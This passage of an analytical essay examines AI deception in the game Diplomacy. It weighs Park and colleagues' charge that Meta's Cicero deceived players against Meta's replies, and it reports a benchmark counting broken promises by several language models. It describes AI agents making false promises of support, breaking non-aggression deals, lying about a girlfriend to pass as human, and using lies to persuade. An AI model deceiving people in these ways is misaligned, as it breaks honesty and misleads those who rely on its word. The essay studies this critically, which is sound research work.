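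Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the largest, 51.2%. The evidence that lying helps a model win is mixed. Kimi-K2 was also the strongest of the four, but Mistral-Small, one of the weakest models in the benchmark, broke about 46%, judging by its rates for the different kinds of promise. Duffy and colleagues found no clear relationship between broken promises and model size. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and neither o3 nor Claude Opus 4 was among them.

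These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all its messages to humans rather than of its promises. They also include failures that may have nothing to do with deceit. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues read this as a sign that models understand which promises would put them at a disadvantage if kept. A simpler explanation is that staying neutral mostly requires doing nothing, while a support order is easy to get wrong. The benchmark's game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

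The judging adds further uncertainty. When the researchers ran GPT-4o three times on 50 messages with different randomness settings, the runs agreed 84% of the time. This shows that the model was fairly consistent, but it could still have made the same mistakes each time.

The evidence on o3 does not support calling it simply a backstabber. Other players reported unusually good relations with it for a power of its size. In games without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the benchmark's scale, which combines survival, supply centers and early victory. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations held o3 back because it was reluctant to take territory from its allies. Its popularity does not show that it was honest, since a skilled deceiver would also be well liked, but o3 gained no measurable advantage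 over Kimi-K2 from being able to send messages.

Duffy and colleagues tested lying more directly in an experiment on persuasion. They set up a position in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations by a particular method. Mistral-Small played the other powers. Lying got another power to soften its view of Turkey in 11% of cases. Both lying and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness.

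## What the transcripts show: the charge of premeditated deception and Meta's answer

A count of broken promises can't show whether Cicero intended to keep them when it made them. Peter Park and four co-authors looked for evidence of its intentions in its conversations. Meta had released data from Cicero's games alongside the *Science* paper, and in an August 2023 preprint they reported numerous deceptions that the paper had not mentioned. *Patterns* published their article, a survey of deception by AI systems, on 10 May 2024.

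The claim that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful" first made Park suspicious. Aron reports in *AI already 'skilled' at deception; should we be worried?* that Park thought it sounded "suspiciously rosy and overconfident" for a scientific journal. Park reasoned that players gain an advantage by betraying their allies at pivotal moments, so it was odd that an agent would reach the top 10% without doing so.

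### A definition without beliefs or goals

In both the preprint and the *Patterns* version, Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of "some outcome other than the truth". People usually explain a lie by what the liar believes and wants, but it is hard to say whether an AI system believes or wants anything, so the definition concerns behavior. Under it, a system deceives if it regularly acts in ways that tend to give people false beliefs, and does so because it is optimizing for something other than truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating text. The practical test is whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human.

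This suits assessing risk, since a victim of fraud loses just as much whether or not the machine believed anything. It is also very broad. It covers Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, because Pluribus bluffs, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, because AlphaStar sends troops in one direction in the video game *StarCraft II* while preparing to attack elsewhere.

The definition fits the main charge against Cicero, premeditated deception, less well. Deception in this sense is a regular pattern, which a single conversation can't establish. The definition also leaves out plans, and whether a deception was premeditated depends on what Cicero was planning. Plans do matter in Park and colleagues' account of an honest commitment, which the speaker must mean when making it and must then keep. One can apply both requirements to Cicero without a theory of machine minds by treating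 its planned moves as what it meant.

### What Meta claimed, and when

Mike Lewis, one of the lead researchers, tweeted the best-known statement of Meta's position in November 2022. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes him saying Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". The LessWrong post *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* also includes the part in between, where Lewis says Cicero's messages "correspond to actions it currently plans to take".

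Park and colleagues quote only the words "never intentionally backstab", and take them to mean that Cicero would not attack its allies. Lewis's claim was weaker, since on his account Cicero could promise peace, then change its plan and attack, without intentionally backstabbing anyone. Evidence that it attacked an ally therefore doesn't refute him. He would be wrong if Cicero made a promise it already planned to break.

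Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion on the team, went further, telling Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, even if that meant announcing an attack to the victim. He argued that a player who admits to attacking is more believable when promising not to attack, and said that the best human players learn that lying is a poor strategy. Meta makes the same point on its *AI Gameplay* web page, under the heading "Using honesty as a tactic".

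Goff knows expert play far better than Park does, but he gave no figures. Meta's published matches between programs also did not show that tying messages to plans raised Cicero's score. Goff may also be describing his own style. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* discounts his view somewhat because he seems to be an unusually cooperative player.

The same post quotes a less flattering explanation from Adam Lerer, another lead researcher. He wrote that Cicero was bad at judging the long-term consequences of a lie, and that this was one reason "why we abandoned" deception. The post's author wonders whether Meta first tried to build a deceptive Cicero and gave up because it didn't work. Whether or not it did, the same weakness would also keep Cicero from judging the consequences of breaking a promise.

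Meta said much less when *Patterns* published the article. An Agence France-Presse report in the Taipei Times (2024) said that Meta "did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions". Meta called Cicero "purely a research project", with models "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. (In 2022 it had suggested that an AI like Cicero might one day control characters in video games.) The quoted statement addresses whether Cicero is dangerous but does not discuss any of the conversations. Declining to contest the charge did not amount to admitting it, so the individual cases have to be argued from the transcripts and Cicero's design.

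### Two abandoned agreements

In one case, from game 438141, Cicero played France and agreed with England on a demilitarized zone that both would keep their units out of. Soon afterwards, it proposed to Germany that they attack England together.

A change of plan is enough to explain this, and the account gives no evidence that Cicero was planning the attack when it made the agreement. Agreeing to a demilitarized zone also means promising to stay out from then on, but Cicero's planner chose moves only for the current turn. Cicero could agree when it planned to stay out that turn, but it had no plan to stay out later.

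In another case, Cicero was playing Austria and attacked the human playing Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey", and added that it had expected Russia to betray it afterwards. Park and colleagues say that Cicero here "explained its deception", but the explanation, if true, means that Cicero attacked pre-emptively because it expected Russia to break the agreement.

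There are no particular grounds for believing the explanation, because intents contain no reasons and the language model had to supply one itself. It may still have been right, since the planner estimates how likely each opponent is to attack. Those estimates would show whether Cicero expected a stab from Russia.

In both cases Cicero failed the requirement to keep its commitments, though it may have been sincere when it made the promises. Its conduct looks worse because it gave no warning, so England and Russia kept relying on promises that no longer matched its plans.

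An ally's trust can itself give Cicero a reason to change its plan and attack. Suppose Bohemia is empty and Cicero, playing Italy, sincerely offers to let Austria have it. Austria agrees and says it will send its army there from Vienna. Cicero, which has an army next door in Tyrolia, now predicts that Vienna will be empty. It recomputes its plan, finds that taking Vienna is worth more than keeping its word, and attacks. Austria loses Vienna because it believed Cicero's messages, even though each one matched Cicero's plan when it was sent.

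*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* reproduces a comment in which the writer Gwern Branwen makes the general point that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property", so honest components can form a deceptive system. The Vienna example is inferred from how Cicero works, not observed in its games. If it happened regularly, though, it would meet Park and colleagues' definition better than any single lie. Cicero would repeatedly give people false beliefs because it was optimizing for its score, without ever planning to deceive them.

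### The North Sea

The most serious charge also comes from game 438141. Cicero, playing France, asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, off England's east coast, and they agreed to invade it. Cicero then told England that it would defend England there if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and added, "England thinks I'm supporting him."

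Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, meaning that Cicero never intended to keep the commitment. They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero had planned the betrayal with Germany before it approached England.

Park and colleagues infer Cicero's plan from its conversations instead of citing the plan itself. They treat what it told Germany as the real plan and what it told England as the pretense. In a human player, this sequence would be strong evidence of deception, because people who hatch a plot with one player and then reassure the victim are nearly always carrying out the plot. But Cicero was no more bound by its agreement with Germany than by its promise to England. Its plan was whatever the planner had computed most recently.

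Cicero has only one set of planned orders at a time, and those orders can't both support England and withhold support. It could still have sent these messages in several ways, all of them inferred from its design.

Cicero may have changed its plan twice. After the talk with Germany, the conversation with England could have made supporting England look better. England, trusting Cicero, then left the North Sea exposed, as Austria had left Vienna empty, and this could have made the attack look better again. In that case, each message was sincere when Cicero sent it. The order of events makes this explanation less likely, because it requires two reversals, rather than one, that happen to produce a perfect plot, but that is still quite possible in a system that replans after every message.

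The promise may instead have concerned a later turn. Players write their orders before they know who will attack, so a fleet can't respond to an invasion in the same turn. An offer to help "if anyone invades" is a promise either to order support now, which Cicero's plan should control, or to help on a later turn, which the planner would not have decided. In the second case, Cicero would have been neither sincere nor insincere.

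Finally, Cicero may have been planning to let Germany in when it promised England support, and the imperfect check on its messages may have missed the contradiction. The commitment would then have been false from the start, as Park and colleagues say, and hard to dismiss as a slip. The language model might have produced the false promise by accident, but the value filter favored messages that helped Cicero's planned move, so Cicero would have been more likely to send a reassurance that kept England from defending itself.

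The remark to Germany about what England thinks fits each of these explanations. The language model could read Cicero's conversation with England when it wrote to Germany, and a human plotter might well pass on such a detail. The remark shows that Cicero's messages accurately described England's false belief and used it to encourage an attack, which is more than a failure to keep England informed. It does not show that Cicero made the promise in order to create that belief.

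Whether Cicero could premeditate deception depends on what the word means. If it only means making a commitment that contradicts the speaker's plan at the time, Cicero could do that within a single turn. But Park and colleagues also write that it planned "in advance to build a fake alliance" so that the other player would leave themselves undefended. That would require working out a series of messages, predicting how England would react, and timing the attack accordingly. Cicero's planner chose moves for the current turn and did not plan conversations, and its value filter assessed one message at a time. The published design had no component that could have planned the scheme Park and colleagues describe, though the messages could still add up to one.

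The plans that Cicero computed before each of these messages would largely settle the dispute. If Cicero was already planning to help Germany, or to leave England without support, when it wrote to England, Lewis's claim is wrong in this case. If it was planning to support England, Park and colleagues are wrong to say that it never meant to.

### The girlfriend on the phone

In the last case, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, a human player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the lead researchers, had made the exchange public in 2022. Park and colleagues call the answer a "bald-faced lie" that may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it as a human.

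The statement was false, and no change of plan can excuse it. But Cicero had no record of its absence to report or conceal, and its planner only supplied moves for the answer. The language model produced the sort of excuse that people give. The excuse was not a lie in the strict sense of a statement the speaker believes is false. It could still count as deception under Park and colleagues' definition if Cicero regularly made such statements, because the definition includes false statements that result from imitating people.

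The more important false belief was that Cicero was human. Meta had chosen to allow that belief, and the invented girlfriend helped to maintain it. Responsibility for that lies more with the experiment than with anything Cicero learned.

### Does deception matter in a game that allows it?

Diplomacy's rules allow lying, and every player knows it. England's player may have been annoyed to lose the North Sea but suffered no wrong beyond what the game invites. On this view, Cicero's broken promises are no more troubling than a poker program's bluff. Meta's 2024 statement supports this view, since a model that can only play Diplomacy can't defraud anyone.

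Park and Simon Goldstein's article in The Conversation, *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, calls this thinking short-sighted because capabilities developed for games can contribute to deceptive products. That argument is weak for Cicero in particular, because Cicero's intents are orders to armies and fleets, and much of its skill lies in predicting such orders. But the general method of steering a language model towards a goal could be put to other uses, as Meta's researchers acknowledged. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) mentions defrauding a conversation partner as a possible misuse and calls for more research on safeguards before anyone deploys such technology.

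Park and colleagues have a better reply, which doesn't depend on harm. Meta set out to make Cicero honest and announced that it had largely succeeded, whereas nobody promised that Pluribus would be honest. If Meta failed, that is informative even though the stakes were only a board game. Live Science's *'Master of deception'* quotes Park saying that Meta "failed to train its AI to win honestly". In the preprint, Park and colleagues draw the lesson that AI systems can "unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when people try to build honest ones.

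Meta did not build what most people would call an honest ally. The evidence that Cicero *learned* to deceive is much weaker, because its self-play involved no messages. Its unreliable promises came from Meta's design, including what it left out. The lesson is therefore more that the designers chose too narrow a standard of honesty than that deception emerged against their wishes.

### How often, and with what effect

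Park and colleagues write that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies", but they describe only four episodes. Two come from the same game, and they credit the other two to earlier accounts by other people. Nobody can tell whether game 438141 was typical without a count of all Cicero's commitments in the league, or at least those in a random sample of games. It would be just as important to compare Cicero with the humans in the same games, who were also free to lie.

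The low rate of broken commitments in later games against humans doesn't settle the question in Meta's favor, because it could leave out false offers of alliance, the kind of deception at issue in the North Sea.

It is even harder to establish whether deception helped Cicero win. Park and colleagues say that it did in game 438141, where Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But an agent with good tactics would win some games by a wide margin anyway, and whatever Cicero did in a game chosen from its victories will look effective. Jonathan May, who worked on the later games, told USC Viterbi that Cicero was good because it "knows what moves to make" and that it struggled to be "really convincing or duplicitous". His assessment differs sharply from the preprint's "expert liar", although the people in his games knew they were facing a bot and were on their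 guard.

To show that the promise about the North Sea mattered, one would need to know whether England would otherwise have defended that sea, whether the defense would have held against France and Germany together, and whether Cicero would then have finished with fewer centers. One can't determine any of this from the messages alone, but could at least estimate it by replaying the game from that turn many times, with and without the promise.
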